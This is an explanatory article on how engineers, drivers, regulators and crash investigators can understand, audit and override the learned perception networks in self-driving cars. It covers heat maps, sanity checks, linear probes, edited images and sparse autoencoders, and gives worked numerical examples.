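# Understanding, auditing and overriding learned perception in self-driving cars

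## How a driving system sees, and who needs to look inside it

A self-driving car is a road vehicle whose computer steers, brakes and accelerates for at least part of a journey. The Society of Automotive Engineers' scale for such cars runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (no human needed in any traffic situation). A Level 2 car drives under a person's constant supervision. At Level 3 the driver may do other things but must be ready to take over at any moment (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024, *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving*). Robotaxis, which carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, are Level 4.

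Before the computer can steer, it has to work out what surrounds the car. Learned perception does this with neural networks that turn sensor data into a description of the scene. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic arranged in layers. A training procedure adjusts its multipliers, called weights, over a great many examples until the outputs are right, so no engineer writes the weights, and reading them is almost no help in understanding the network. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the robotaxi company Waymo says that lidar, which measures distance with laser light, captures the three-dimensional shape of the scene, cameras capture signs and the colours of traffic lights, and radar measures speed and works through rain and fog. Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world* puts the volume of sensor data at tens of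 millions of numbers, ten times a second.

People want to understand, audit and override these networks. Understanding a network means finding out what it responds to in the scene and how that leads to its output. Auditing a system means examining whether it works for acceptable reasons and within stated limits. Overriding it means preventing a learned output from deciding what the car does. Being able to do one of these doesn't mean being able to do the others. For example, a driver can brake to override a system she doesn't understand. How hard each task is depends a good deal on how the engineers built the system.

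### One image through a chain of modules

A self-driving car's front camera captures a frame at dusk. The street is wet, a cyclist is about to pass a parked van, and a traffic light further on is red. The computer receives the frame as a grid of numbers, three per pixel, or 15 million for a five-megapixel camera.

In a modular system, separate programs run in sequence, each passing its results to the next. A detector draws a box around an object and labels it, for example "cyclist, 22 metres ahead, confidence 0.93". A tracker matches the box with boxes from earlier frames and calculates the cyclist's speed. A prediction module lists likely paths, perhaps with a 70% chance that the cyclist swings left around the van. The planner chooses a path that slows the car and leaves the cyclist room, and the control module converts that path into a steering angle and brake pressure. The field's early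 successes were built this way, including Stanley, the car that completed a long desert race in 2005, as Zablocki, Ben-Younes and colleagues (2021) recount in *Explainability of deep vision-based autonomous driving systems*.

A person can read what is passed on at every handover. If the car passes the cyclist too closely, an engineer can check whether the cyclist was on the list, then whether the position was right, then whether the predicted path was right, and so on until they find the error. Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024), in *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, consider this traceability the main advantage of the design. The drawback they identify is that errors also carry forward and accumulate.

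The boxes are intermediate outputs, which a network learns to produce in a format that people designed. Lane maps are another kind, and so are occupancy grids, which divide the space around the car into cells and mark each one free or occupied. Internal activations, by contrast, are the numbers that each layer of the detector computes on the way to the box, in a format that nobody designed. So even in a modular system, engineers can read only the outputs passed between modules. An engineer who sees "cyclist, 0.93" still can't tell whether the wheels, the rider's posture or a reflective jacket produced the score.

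### The same image through one network

An end-to-end model doesn't have to be divided into separate modules. Its makers train one network as a whole to turn sensor data into a driving path or into steering and acceleration. In a June 2026 talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads AI at Tesla, said that seven cameras and thirty seconds of history amount to roughly two billion input tokens (small pieces of data). The network turns these into two output tokens, the next steering value and the next acceleration. He said the hard part is learning the correct causes. A network could just as well link shaking tree branches to braking.

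Elluswamy grants that splitting a driving system into modules makes it easier to debug, but thinks it puts a low ceiling on performance. One of his examples is a giant puddle in the car's lane, with the oncoming lane empty and visible a long way ahead. The car should use the oncoming lane to drive around the puddle, but it is very hard to write a rule that gets this and thousands of similar small judgements right. A hand-designed interface between modules also discards information. A programmer's record for a vehicle might hold its type, its speed and whether a turn signal is on, as Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* describes, and the planner receives nothing else about the vehicle.

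Removing the list of objects between perception and planning makes a driving system harder to test. With the list, engineers can check the detected objects against hand-labelled recordings. They can give the planner a perfect list and see whether it still makes mistakes, to find out which half is at fault. They can also swap in a new detector and rerun only the detector's tests. They can't do any of this without the list.

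However, Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo said in an interview cited by Understanding AI that "end-to-end" describes a training strategy, not an architecture. During training, the error in the final path travels backwards through the network and adjusts every weight it passes. Engineers can train a system this way even if it still has separate modules. The modules may then pass each other learned vectors, which are lists of numbers whose format emerged in training. The diagram still shows a boundary between the modules, but a person who inspects these vectors can't read them.

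Makers can restore some readability by adding extra outputs. By Elluswamy's account, Tesla's network also predicts vehicles, traffic lights and road boundaries, reconstructs the scene in three dimensions and answers in language. If the car parks too close to a white car, engineers can check whether the reconstruction got the geometry wrong. Elluswamy also says these outputs allow guarantees about rare situations, which seems too strong. A correct extra output shows that the information was available somewhere in the network, but not that the steering used it, because the network can compute the steering without going through that output.

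A vision-language-action model takes in images and text and produces both language and a driving path. For the dusk frame, it might return a path that slows the car behind the cyclist and a sentence giving the parked van as the reason. A current example is Alpamayo 2 Super, part of a family that NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026) presents as open models for robotaxis and other Level 4 vehicles. NVIDIA says its outputs include the path, a written "chain of causation", a short label for the manoeuvre, such as "yield", and answers to questions that point to regions of the camera image. The company says that the path and text together help developers diagnose whether a failure began in perception, in reasoning or in the choice of action. This is true if the text describes what actually produced the path, which only experiments can establish.

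### Testing the whole car

When a driving system's parts can't be tested separately, testers have to rely more on how the whole system behaves. An open-loop test plays back recorded driving and compares the path the model proposes at each moment with what the recorded driver did. The model's proposals don't change the recording, so the other traffic is, as Waymo puts it, "completely indifferent to your actions". In a closed-loop test, the scene changes in response to what the car does, so if it brakes, the simulated car behind brakes as well.

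The difference matters because, as Zablocki and colleagues point out, test scores rely on examples being independent of one another, while a car's actions change the examples that follow. Suppose a model steers twenty centimetres too far to the right. It scores nearly full marks at every frame in replay, but in a closed loop the error can add up until the car is somewhere its training data hardly cover.

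Tesla runs closed-loop tests in a neural-network simulator that generates video for all eight cameras. Elluswamy showed a clip in which an older version of the driving software came close to a pedestrian walking a dog at night and the human driver intervened. In a simulation of the same scene, newer software gave the pedestrian more room. This is useful evidence about a known failure, but such tests are weaker evidence about unknown ones, because the simulator and the driving network learn from the same dataset and an object missing from it may well be missing from both.

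### What the companies say they run

Waymo's system is a hybrid that passes both learned vectors, called embeddings, and human-readable information between its parts. Tsui's *ML at Waymo* (2026) shows three blocks. A sensor fusion encoder takes in camera, lidar and radar data and outputs objects and embeddings. A vision-language model outputs embeddings and text. A "world decoder" turns all of this into driving actions and predictions about other road users. Waymo says in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) that training signals run through the entire model, and that it keeps readable objects, attributes and road elements alongside the embeddings to check correctness while the car drives. In its example of a vehicle on fire, the lane past the fire may be free, so geometry alone gives no reason to stop, but the language model can supply a signal to turn around. A separate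 layer then checks every proposed path before the car follows it.

Tesla is at the other end. Elluswamy describes one network that takes in camera video, audio, maps and navigation and outputs the next action. In June 2026 Tesla was running a driverless version in Austin, Houston and Dallas and shipping self-driving software to 1.3 million vehicles. The British company Wayve takes a similar approach. In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, describes a single large network between sensors and motion. According to the 2026 funding announcement on the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan site, Wayve's robotaxis were due to start commercial trials with Uber that year. NVIDIA, which sells to carmakers, uses both approaches. Its DRIVE AV software runs a safety-certified perception and planning stack beside an end-to-end stack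 that contains Alpamayo.

These accounts come from the companies themselves, and each company has a product to distinguish from the others. Understanding AI suggests that the real differences are smaller than either camp admits, and notes that Wayve's diagram of its supposedly unified model includes a "safety expert sub-system" about which little is public. In all the accounts, the systems have large learned components and at least some readable output, kept or added for checking, but most of the computation is in activations.

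### What an activation looks like

Suppose one layer of a network has only two units, each of which computes one number. For an image of a red traffic light the layer produces (3, 4), and for a green one (4, −3). Each pair is an activation. Someone who watched only the first unit would conclude that it responds slightly more to green. Now take the direction (0.6, 0.8) and score each activation against it, by multiplying entry by entry and adding up:

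- red light: 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5
- green light: 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × (−3) = 0

The direction separates the two lights cleanly, though neither unit on its own is a "red light unit". Such a direction is a feature, meaning a direction or pattern in the activations that responds to something in the input, whether or not people have a name for it. It becomes a concept when people look at the images that score highest and call it "red light". They can get the name wrong, for example if brake lamps also score 5.

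Single units are hard to interpret for two reasons. First, the next layer works with weighted sums, so it can use a feature spread over several units as well as a feature held in one, and ordinary training does little to favor keeping each feature in its own unit. Second, a street scene can contain far more kinds of things than a layer has units, and a network can represent extra features if their directions overlap a little. Researchers call this superposition.

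Two units can represent three features if their directions lie 120 degrees apart: red light at (1, 0), cyclist at (−0.5, 0.87) and wet road at (−0.5, −0.87). The first unit then responds to all three, though they are unrelated. A cyclist alone scores 1 on the cyclist direction and −0.5 on the other two, so a later layer that ignores negative scores identifies it correctly. A cyclist on a wet road gives the sum (−1, 0), and each of those two features scores only 0.5. When there is also a red light, as in the dusk frame, the sum is (0, 0), the same as if none of the three features were present.

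Real layers have hundreds or thousands of units, so collisions are much milder than this, and the packing is worthwhile as long as most features are absent from most images. But an engineer who inspects units one at a time will often find no clear pattern, or worse, a plausible explanation that covers only one of the several things a unit responds to. Sparse autoencoders are networks meant to undo the packing by rewriting an activation as a sum of a few separate features.

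### Four people and their questions

An engineer fixing a fault has the most access to the system and usually has days to use it. The common routine, as Zablocki and colleagues describe it, is to break test results down by situation, find where the model does badly, add examples of that kind and train again. When this stops helping, the engineer has to know why the network makes the mistake. A heat map showing that the van influenced the network's output is of little use unless it suggests a repair.

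Omeiza and Kunze, in *2.8 Explainability*, call the safety driver the auxiliary driver, an occupant who can take part in the driving. According to Atakishiyev and colleagues, a takeover usually takes a few seconds, including both the car's request and the driver's own manoeuvre. That is too little time to read activations, but early notice of what the car is about to do helps. Tesla's FSD V15, which Nedelea reported on in November 2026 in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto*, draws the surroundings on the screen and marks the car's planned turns and parking spaces. One early user could see which parking space the car had picked, but tapping a different one did nothing, and he had to switch to manual to choose it. Explanations may also help people beforehand. In a user study that Omeiza and Kunze report, people who heard why the car had not done something else outperformed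 the other groups in every kind of driving event except near misses. The study measured what people learned from explanations, not whether they braked sooner. A Level 4 taxi has no safety driver, so any override in the moment has to come from elsewhere in the system.

A regulator needs to know whether the car behaves safely throughout its operational design domain, the conditions for which the maker says it is fit. An explanation of one frame is little evidence of that. Kuznietsov and colleagues name auditing and certification as the regulator's reasons for wanting transparency. The regulator also needs a standard to audit against, and Zablocki and colleagues observe that it is hard even to specify what a neural network should satisfy.

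The crash investigator is in the opposite position, with one event, plenty of time and only the evidence that survived. Omeiza and Kunze quote a recommendation by Britain's National Physical Laboratory that investigators should be able to interrogate automated decision systems after an incident, with key data stored from before, during and after it. Legal powers aside, what investigators can find depends on the system's architecture. A log of boxes and predicted paths shows what the system reported about the cyclist. To recover the activations behind that report, the investigator has to run the network again, which is possible only if the maker kept the raw sensor data, the exact software version and any state the network carried over from the preceding seconds.

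## Finding what the network responded to: heat maps, probes and edited images

Suppose the car from the dusk frame drives through the red light. The engineer runs the stored frame through the detector again and finds that "red light" scored 0.08, below the 0.5 at which the detector reports one. Perception failed, but the score doesn't show why. Doshi-Velez and Kortz, whom Zablocki and colleagues cite, hold that an explanation should answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors in a decision were, whether changing a given factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar-looking cases came out differently. Engineers usually try heat maps first to find the main factors. Edited images test whether a change would have mattered. Probes help compare this frame with a similar one in which the car stopped, because they can show the layer at which information about the light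 disappears.

### Heat maps from gradients

A heat map colours the parts of an image by how much they contributed to one output. The simplest kind uses the gradient, ∂S/∂x, where S is the score for that output and x is the image. The gradient gives the rate at which the score changes as each pixel changes. Training software already computes gradients, so a map takes about as much computation as one training step on one image.

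In 2016, Bojarski and colleagues trained a driving network on recordings of human drivers. Zablocki and colleagues cite Bojarski and colleagues' 2018 work as an example of looking for the image regions most useful to a driving model's decision.

A gradient describes only tiny changes, which can mislead. Say the score rises with the redness of the lamp until redness reaches 1, then stays at 1. If the lamp's redness is 3, the gradient is zero and the map leaves the lamp dark, although the lamp produced the whole score. Integrated gradients, one of the methods that Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, deals with this by starting from a baseline image x̄, often plain black, and adding up the gradients on the way to the real image:

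IG(x) = (x − x̄) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα

In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first third of the path and 0 after that, so its average is 1/3, and 3 × 1/3 recovers the full score of 1. The method requires a few dozen passes through the network. It also introduces a new problem when the baseline is black, because x − x̄ is then zero for every black pixel, and the heat map can't highlight a pedestrian's black coat no matter how much the coat affects the score.

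Grad-CAM works on a late layer instead of on pixels. In a convolutional network, the output of such a layer is a stack of small maps, A₁, A₂ and so on. Each map records how strongly one learned pattern appears in each cell of a coarse grid over the image. The method has three steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the chosen score S with respect to every cell of every map.
2. Average these gradients over each map to get one weight per map: wₖ = average over all cells of ∂S/∂Aₖ.
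3. Add up the weighted maps and set negative results to zero: heat map = max(0, w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + …).

Suppose map 1 responds to glowing discs and has weight 0.5, and map 2 responds to reflections and has weight −0.3. At the lamp, the maps have values 4 and 1, so the heat is 0.5 × 4 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.7. On the wet road, they have values 1 and 5, which gives −1.0, and the last step changes this to 0. The reflections lowered the red-light score, perhaps by enough to explain the miss, but the heat map is blank where they appear. To see them, the engineer has to repeat the calculation with the sign of the score reversed.

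People often rescale each heat map to run from 0 to 1, as in *Does Federated Training Degrade Explainability?* (2026), a study of deepfake detectors. A map for a score of 0.08 then looks as vivid as one for 0.95. The grid is also coarse. If a cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, a distant traffic light 12 pixels wide shares its cell with the pole and the sky behind it. Even a sharp spot on the lamp shows only where the evidence was. The network may have responded to the lamp's colour, its round shape or its height above the road, and all three would produce the same spot.

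### Relevance propagation and attention maps

Relevance propagation starts from the output score and distributes it backward through the network, layer by layer, until each pixel has a share. Each unit divides its relevance among the units that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed. In the two-unit example of the previous section, the red light scored 5 on the "red light" direction, so the first unit's share is 1.8 and the second's is 3.2. The green light scored 2.4 − 2.4 = 0, so the rule would have to divide by zero. Practical versions add a small constant or treat positive and negative contributions separately, and the map depends on which version the engineer picks. The method also needs its own implementation for each architecture and has proved hard to apply to transformers, as Beemelmanns, Zahr and Eckstein (2023) note in *Explainable Multi-Camera 3D Object Detection with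 Transformer-Based Saliency Maps*.

Many current detectors use transformers, which can provide a map with almost no extra computation. SpatialDETR, the six-camera detector that Beemelmanns and colleagues examined, keeps a list of vectors called object queries, each of which gathers information about one possible object. Every layer compares a query q with a key vector k for each image patch and turns the results into weights that add up to 1, using softmax(q·k/√d), where d is a fixed size. The query then takes in information from the patches in proportion to these weights, which an attention map displays.

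For pedestrians, Beemelmanns and colleagues found that the six layers concentrated on different parts of the body, especially the lower torso and legs, so a map from one layer is incomplete. They compared ways of combining layers by covering the highest-scoring pixels first and measuring how fast detection quality fell. Taking the maximum over all layers did about as well as an adapted Grad-CAM, and both beat the last layer alone. All the maps beat a random one.

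An attention weight shows how much the query took from a patch, but not how that affected the score. A heavily weighted patch can lower the score. In later layers, a patch's vector may also carry information from elsewhere in the image. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Can Attribution Predict Risk?* that attention may not match the evidence behind a decision, especially in planners with many components.

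Beemelmanns and colleagues produce maps only for objects that score above the detection threshold, so their method returns nothing for the missed red light. The engineer can lower the threshold and explain the light's weak score of 0.08, or explain what the network reported instead. If the network proposed no candidate near the light, there is no score to trace back to the input, and probes or edited images are better tools.

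### Does the map depend on what the network learned?

Zablocki and colleagues caution that people may choose after-the-fact explanations because they are persuasive. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed two checks for heat maps. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, working from the output to the input, and redrew the heat map at each stage. In the second, they trained a network on randomly shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. A map that explains what a network has learned should change in both cases.

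Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed when the researchers randomised the network's layers. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, gave almost the same picture of a bird however many layers were randomised, and so did its combination with Grad-CAM. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that finds outlines without any learning. With integrated gradients, the sign of each pixel's contribution became unrelated to the original almost at once, but the outline of the bird stayed visible because the method multiplies by the pixel values. Someone judging by eye could mistake a map from a randomised network for one from the trained network.

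Later repeats of the check mostly fit this pattern. In *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019), relevance propagation still showed the bird after several blocks of the network were randomised, and a modified version removed much of it. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the methods that leave gradients unmodified all respond to randomised weights. The maps of a vision transformer changed strongly in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), and Grad-CAM maps of diseased leaves became nearly uniform in *AgroVisNet* (2026). Beemelmanns and colleagues ran the check on their driving detector, and it passed.

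However, passing the checks proves little, and they are useful mainly for ruling methods out. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, treats them as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should meet. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022) reports that Yona and Greenfeld showed in 2021 that the outcome depends on the data, so the checks alone can't settle which method is better. The outcome also depends on how similarity is measured. For some methods, numerical measures showed a change that was not visible to the eye, a disagreement that *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) also stresses.

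### Recent tests on driving networks

The usual next test is deletion, which covers the hottest pixels first and measures how quickly the network's score falls. If it falls fast, the map found pixels the network needed. Florez-Zela (2026) audited this test in *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift*, using one fixed pedestrian detector and 300 pedestrians from each of two sets of driving recordings, PIE and JAAD.

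The main heat-map method was D-RISE, which needs no access to the network's internals. It covers random parts of the image with masks, records the detector's response to each masked image, and averages the masks, weighted by the response. Regions that tend to be visible when the response is strong appear hot on the map. Each map took 2,000 masks, and Florez-Zela repeated the procedure five times per pedestrian, so explaining one box took 10,000 runs of the detector.

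The deletion score is the area under the falling curve, and a small area is supposed to mean a faithful map. But the curve starts at the detector's original response, so stronger detections tend to have larger areas. Florez-Zela found correlations of 0.70 to 0.82 between the deletion score and detection strength. On PIE, the average area was 0.083 for the least confident third of detections and 0.200 for the most confident. An auditor who relied on these raw scores would conclude that the weakest detections, which are the most relevant to safety, have the most faithful maps. When Florez-Zela compared only detections of similar strength, the maps were still less faithful on PIE than on JAAD in the three middle bands of detection strength. Engineers therefore have to validate a heat-map method again for each new set of recordings.

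Many driving networks, including the end-to-end planner UniAD, merge their camera images into a bird's-eye view, a grid of the surroundings seen from above. A heat map on this grid marks a patch of road, so the engineer still has to work out which pixels from which camera filled it. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem in UniAD and two other planners by covering regions of all six camera images and measuring how far the planned path moved. Their evidence concerns planning and comes from open-loop tests. Each sample took between about 170 and 6,400 seconds, depending on the planner and the method, which is too slow to run in a moving car.

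Yang and colleagues then tried a more modest use of the maps than explanation, testing whether the concentration of heat predicted bad paths. When one sample's planned path hit an obstacle and another's didn't, the measure ranked the first as riskier about 77% of the time. The 10% of unseen samples it flagged as riskiest contained about 40% of the worst path errors, four times as many as a random 10% would. That would help an engineer decide which recordings to look at first, but it misses more than half of the bad cases.

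Lidar detectors also commonly work on a grid seen from above. *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (2026) combined heat maps from many scenes for two such detectors, PointPillars and SECOND. The maps for PointPillars tended to mark the left corner of a car as most important, while those for SECOND marked an L-shaped area. Two detectors can evidently rely on different parts of the same object, so a heat map made before a software update is poor evidence about the new network.

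### Probes: is the information there?

A linear probe tests whether a layer's activations contain some piece of information. The engineer collects labelled images, records the layer's activation f for each one and fits a small classifier:

z = w·f + b

A positive z means "red light present". This is the same calculation as scoring an activation against the direction (0.6, 0.8), except that the fitting procedure finds the direction. Fitting doesn't change the network's weights. It takes little compute, but labelling the examples takes a lot of work, and an outside auditor may not have access to the activations.

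In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) used a driving simulator to make sets of images that differ in only one respect, such as whether a pedestrian is present or which of a truck's blinkers is on. They fitted probes at every layer of several small models and, for most concepts, tested them on a simulated town not used to fit them. The probes detected a pedestrian's presence almost perfectly at 5 to 20 metres and less well at 30 to 50, but could hardly detect the direction a pedestrian was facing anywhere. The blinker is their closest case to a traffic light. From 20 metres on, the image-processing layers seemed to keep too little information for the later layers to determine which side was lit. If probes gave the same result for the missed red light, the engineer would work on the camera resolution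 or the early layers rather than the planner.

Sometimes a probe can read information from a model's activations that the model barely uses in its answers. With the truck 5 metres away, one model answered the blinker question at close to chance level, while a probe on its last layer was nearly perfect. Winter, Englmeier and Flohr (2026) found a similar gap for speed in *Speed in the Blind Spot*. Probes on the activations of three vision-language models estimated the car's own speed with an average error of 4.7 to 5.8 km/h. The models' own answers were off by 10.2 to 16.8 km/h, while always guessing the median speed would have given an error of 10.5 km/h.

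A successful probe for the "red light" concept would not rule out a fault in the network, just as a correct extra output does not rule one out in an end-to-end model. The probe may also detect something that tends to occur with the concept instead of the concept itself. Winter and colleagues used probes to predict the car's speed three seconds ahead with an error of 7.0 to 8.3 km/h, but assuming an unchanged speed gives an error of only 4.1 km/h, so the probes may have been picking up the current speed. A red-light probe could likewise pick up the queue of stopped cars, unless the training images include red lights without queues and queues without red lights.

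A failed probe is also ambiguous, because the network may hold information that the probe missed. Theodoridis and colleagues at first averaged the activations over the whole image, which erases position. When they averaged the left and right halves separately, the probes could read some left–right distinctions that had seemed absent. Their best safeguard was to test probes fitted on simulated pedestrians with real photographs. These probes correctly judged whether a pedestrian was present 82% to 98% of the time, depending on the model. Another easy safeguard is to fit the same probe to shuffled labels, which shows how well it can do by luck and memorisation.

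### Edited images: would a change have mattered?

The most direct test is to change only one thing in the picture and run the network again. For the missed light, the engineer might remove the reflections from the wet road. If the red-light score rises from 0.08 to 0.7, the engineer can tell that the reflections mattered without having to interpret a heat map.

Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *What Do They See?*, applied this to Alpamayo 1, an earlier member of NVIDIA's model family. In 210 street scenes, they removed the detected objects one at a time, filled each gap with realistic background and measured the average distance between the old and new paths. Removing a red traffic light moved the path by 0.76 metres on average, and removing a green one moved it by 0.23 metres. Red lights should affect the path more than green ones, as they did here, although the software could tell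 the colour of only 119 of the 531 lights.

The ranking of objects within a scene was much less convincing. Alpamayo 1 generates its paths partly at random, and across three runs with different random seeds only about 6% of objects kept the same rank. Panda and colleagues take this as a sign that the model rarely relies on a single object, but sampling noise seems at least as likely an explanation. In one of the 210 scenes the most influential object was a tennis racket, but with rankings this unstable, this is weak evidence that the model responds to rackets. The researchers had also blanked every camera except the front one and supplied a single still image, conditions the model would never encounter on the road.

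The editor is the other source of error. *TrafficImag* (2026) tested image editors on traffic scenes, and the best one succeeded in 90.0% of removals but only 76.7% of insertions. To insert a vehicle, the editor has to get its lane, heading, size, lighting and contact with the ground right. Failures can also be hard to notice. An editor may leave part of the object visible or alter another car, so two people inspected every edited image for *SparseWAM* (2026). They checked that the edit was complete, that the road, other traffic and viewpoint were unchanged, and that the picture looked real. But a network may respond to editing traces too faint for people to see. To test for this, the engineer can have the editor repaint an equally large patch of plain road or sky. If the path moves as much as it did after the original edit, the editing itself is causing the change.

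Editing one input while keeping everything else fixed can make the inputs contradict each other. If the engineer erases a van from the front camera image, it remains in the lidar data, in the side cameras and in the preceding seconds of video. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026), which combines edited images with steering of internal features, replaces only the front camera frame, for example turning a green light red, and keeps the car's past states fixed. This isolates the effect of the image, but a network that uses several sensors or a long history may rightly give little weight to one frame that conflicts with the rest. A small response then doesn't prove that the light was unimportant. To help judge whether a shift is small, *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) reports it relative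 to the shift that blank camera images cause in the same model.

### Matching the method to the question

| The engineer's question | Method | Main cost | Check that must accompany it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which part of the image raised or lowered this score? | Gradient map, integrated gradients or Grad-CAM, run for both signs of the score | One to a few dozen passes, with access to the weights | Randomise the weights and see that the map changes, then cover the hot region and see that the score moves |
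| How does the score divide among the pixels? | Relevance propagation | Separate rules for each architecture | Randomise the weights, and try a second version of the rules |
| Where did a transformer gather its information? | Attention map, combined over layers | Almost none | Cover the high-attention patches and compare with covering random ones |
| Which regions matter, if only inputs and outputs are available? | Random masks, as in D-RISE | Thousands of runs per map | Repeat with new masks, and compare only detections of similar strength |
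| Is the information present in this layer? | Linear probe | Labelled images and access to activations | Test in new places, with shuffled labels and with likely stand-ins removed; intervene on the activations before claiming that the network uses it |
| Would the decision have changed if this object had been different? | Edited image | An image editor, human inspection and repeated runs | Repaint a neutral patch of the same size, and rerun the unedited image with new random seeds |

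## Splitting a network's activity into features that can be named

An engineer who uses probes has to decide in advance what to look for. If they suspect that the network mistook the red light for a brake lamp, they can label brake lamps and fit a probe, but they can't label a cause nobody has thought of. A sparse autoencoder splits a layer's activations into thousands of candidate features without needing labels, and people name the features afterwards.

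A sparse autoencoder is meant to undo superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Most features are absent from any one image, so an activation should be the sum of only a few feature directions. The autoencoder is trained to find a dictionary of directions from which it can rebuild any activation using only a few at a time.

### The procedure

Transformers compute a separate activation for each patch of the image, so the autoencoder works on patches, not whole frames.

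1. Choose a layer, run the driving network on recorded scenes and store the activation x of every patch.
2. Train an encoder that scores x against every entry and keeps only the k largest scores: z = TopK(W_enc(x − b)).
3. In the same training run, learn the dictionary W_dec, which turns the scores back into an activation: x̂ = W_dec z + b. Training adjusts the encoder, the dictionary and the offset b to make the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² as small as possible.
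4. For each entry, look at the patches on which it scored highest and find a name that fits them.

The driving network's weights stay fixed throughout. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) applied this top-k method to large language models. Earlier versions penalised the total size of the scores instead of fixing k. Engineers had to find the right penalty by trial and error, and the penalty pulled every score towards zero.

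Tao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features*, used 4,096 entries and k = 64 on driving networks whose layers have 2,048 or 3,072 units. This reduces a patch from thousands of numbers to 64, and a person can look up the entry for each number. Their activations for about 75,000 scenes filled 3.8 terabytes.

### How a 90% reconstruction loses the red light

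In a layer with two units, the first direction might represent "vehicle" and the second "red light". A patch that shows both has the activation (3, 1), with a squared length of 3² + 1² = 10. With k = 1, the autoencoder keeps only the larger score and rebuilds the activation as (3, 0). This preserves 90% of the squared length but loses the red light entirely.

Training can also produce a worse dictionary that scores better. If red lights in the data usually come with a queue of vehicles, a single entry pointing along (3, 1) rebuilds this patch perfectly. The dictionary then has no red-light entry, and a red light on an empty road, (0, 1), is rebuilt as (0.3, 0.1), which is mostly a faint vehicle.

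Researchers usually report reconstruction as R² = 1 − Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖², where x̄ is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. Because the sums run over all patches, rare features have little effect on the score. If only one patch in a thousand contains a red light of size 1, and patches have an average squared length of 10, leaving out red lights lowers the score by about 0.0001.

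*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four types of autoencoder on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. When some features were much rarer than others, all four types reconstructed the activations with an R² of 0.71, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the top-k type recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent. When all features were equally frequent, the top-k type recovered 99.9% of them, so rarity was the main obstacle for this type. This matters for auditing self-driving cars because many of the features an auditor cares about most are rare on the road.

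How accurately a network's activations must be reconstructed depends on the task. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) gradually coarsened the activations of DINOv3, a general-purpose vision network. Performance at classifying images and outlining objects hardly dropped until R² fell to about 0.8, but estimating depth, which a self-driving car must do, needed an R² of about 0.9 to keep 95% of its accuracy.

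A more direct test is to put the reconstruction back into the network and check whether the network still performs its task. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, ran this test on two models that control robot arms. In OpenVLA, the reconstruction of one middle layer explained 99.9% of the variance, yet the arm's success rate fell from 68% to 0%. In the other model, π0.5, success stayed above 95% at every layer they tried. OpenVLA picks each movement from 256 fixed steps, so a small error can select the wrong step, and the mistakes accumulate. The result also depends on how engineers prepare the activations. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, averaged π0.5's activations over 50 positions before reconstructing them. The reconstruction still explained more than 95% of the variance,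 but success fell from 89.9% to 3.3%.

### Dead entries, memorised scenes and scattered concepts

A dictionary that is too small forces unrelated features to share entries. A large one tends to fill up with dead entries, which are never in the top k. These have no effect on the error, so training never improves them. Gao and colleagues found up to 90% dead entries when they did nothing to prevent them. They got this down to 7% in a dictionary of 16 million entries by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the dictionary and adding a second training goal, in which dead entries reconstruct what the live ones missed. These measures don't always work. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a test on artificial data, some types of autoencoder still had many dead entries when k was small.

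Some of those entries fired, but very rarely, so an engineer should be careful about deleting them. Gao and colleagues count an entry as dead after ten million inputs without a response. One of the networks in the driving study produces 252 patches per frame, so ten million patches come from about 40,000 frames. An entry for overturned lorries could easily not fire in that many frames.

Memorised scenes are the opposite problem, where an entry fires strongly but only on one stretch of road. Its top twenty images may all show a red light because they are consecutive frames from the same junction. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) sorts the features of robot models by how many recordings they appear in, how often they switch on, how long they stay on and how strongly they respond. The same statistics would work for driving. The simplest safeguard is to count drives instead of frames and to check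 every name on drives not used in training.

The third problem is that a single concept can be scattered over many dictionary units, so none of them detects it well. One cause is setting k too high. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, built artificial activations from four features at a time. When they set k to 8, every feature split across several units. Reconstruction keeps improving as k grows, so it can't be used to tell when k is too high. Tao and colleagues found that it improved from k = 32 to 64 and again from 64 to 128, and they chose 64 as a compromise.

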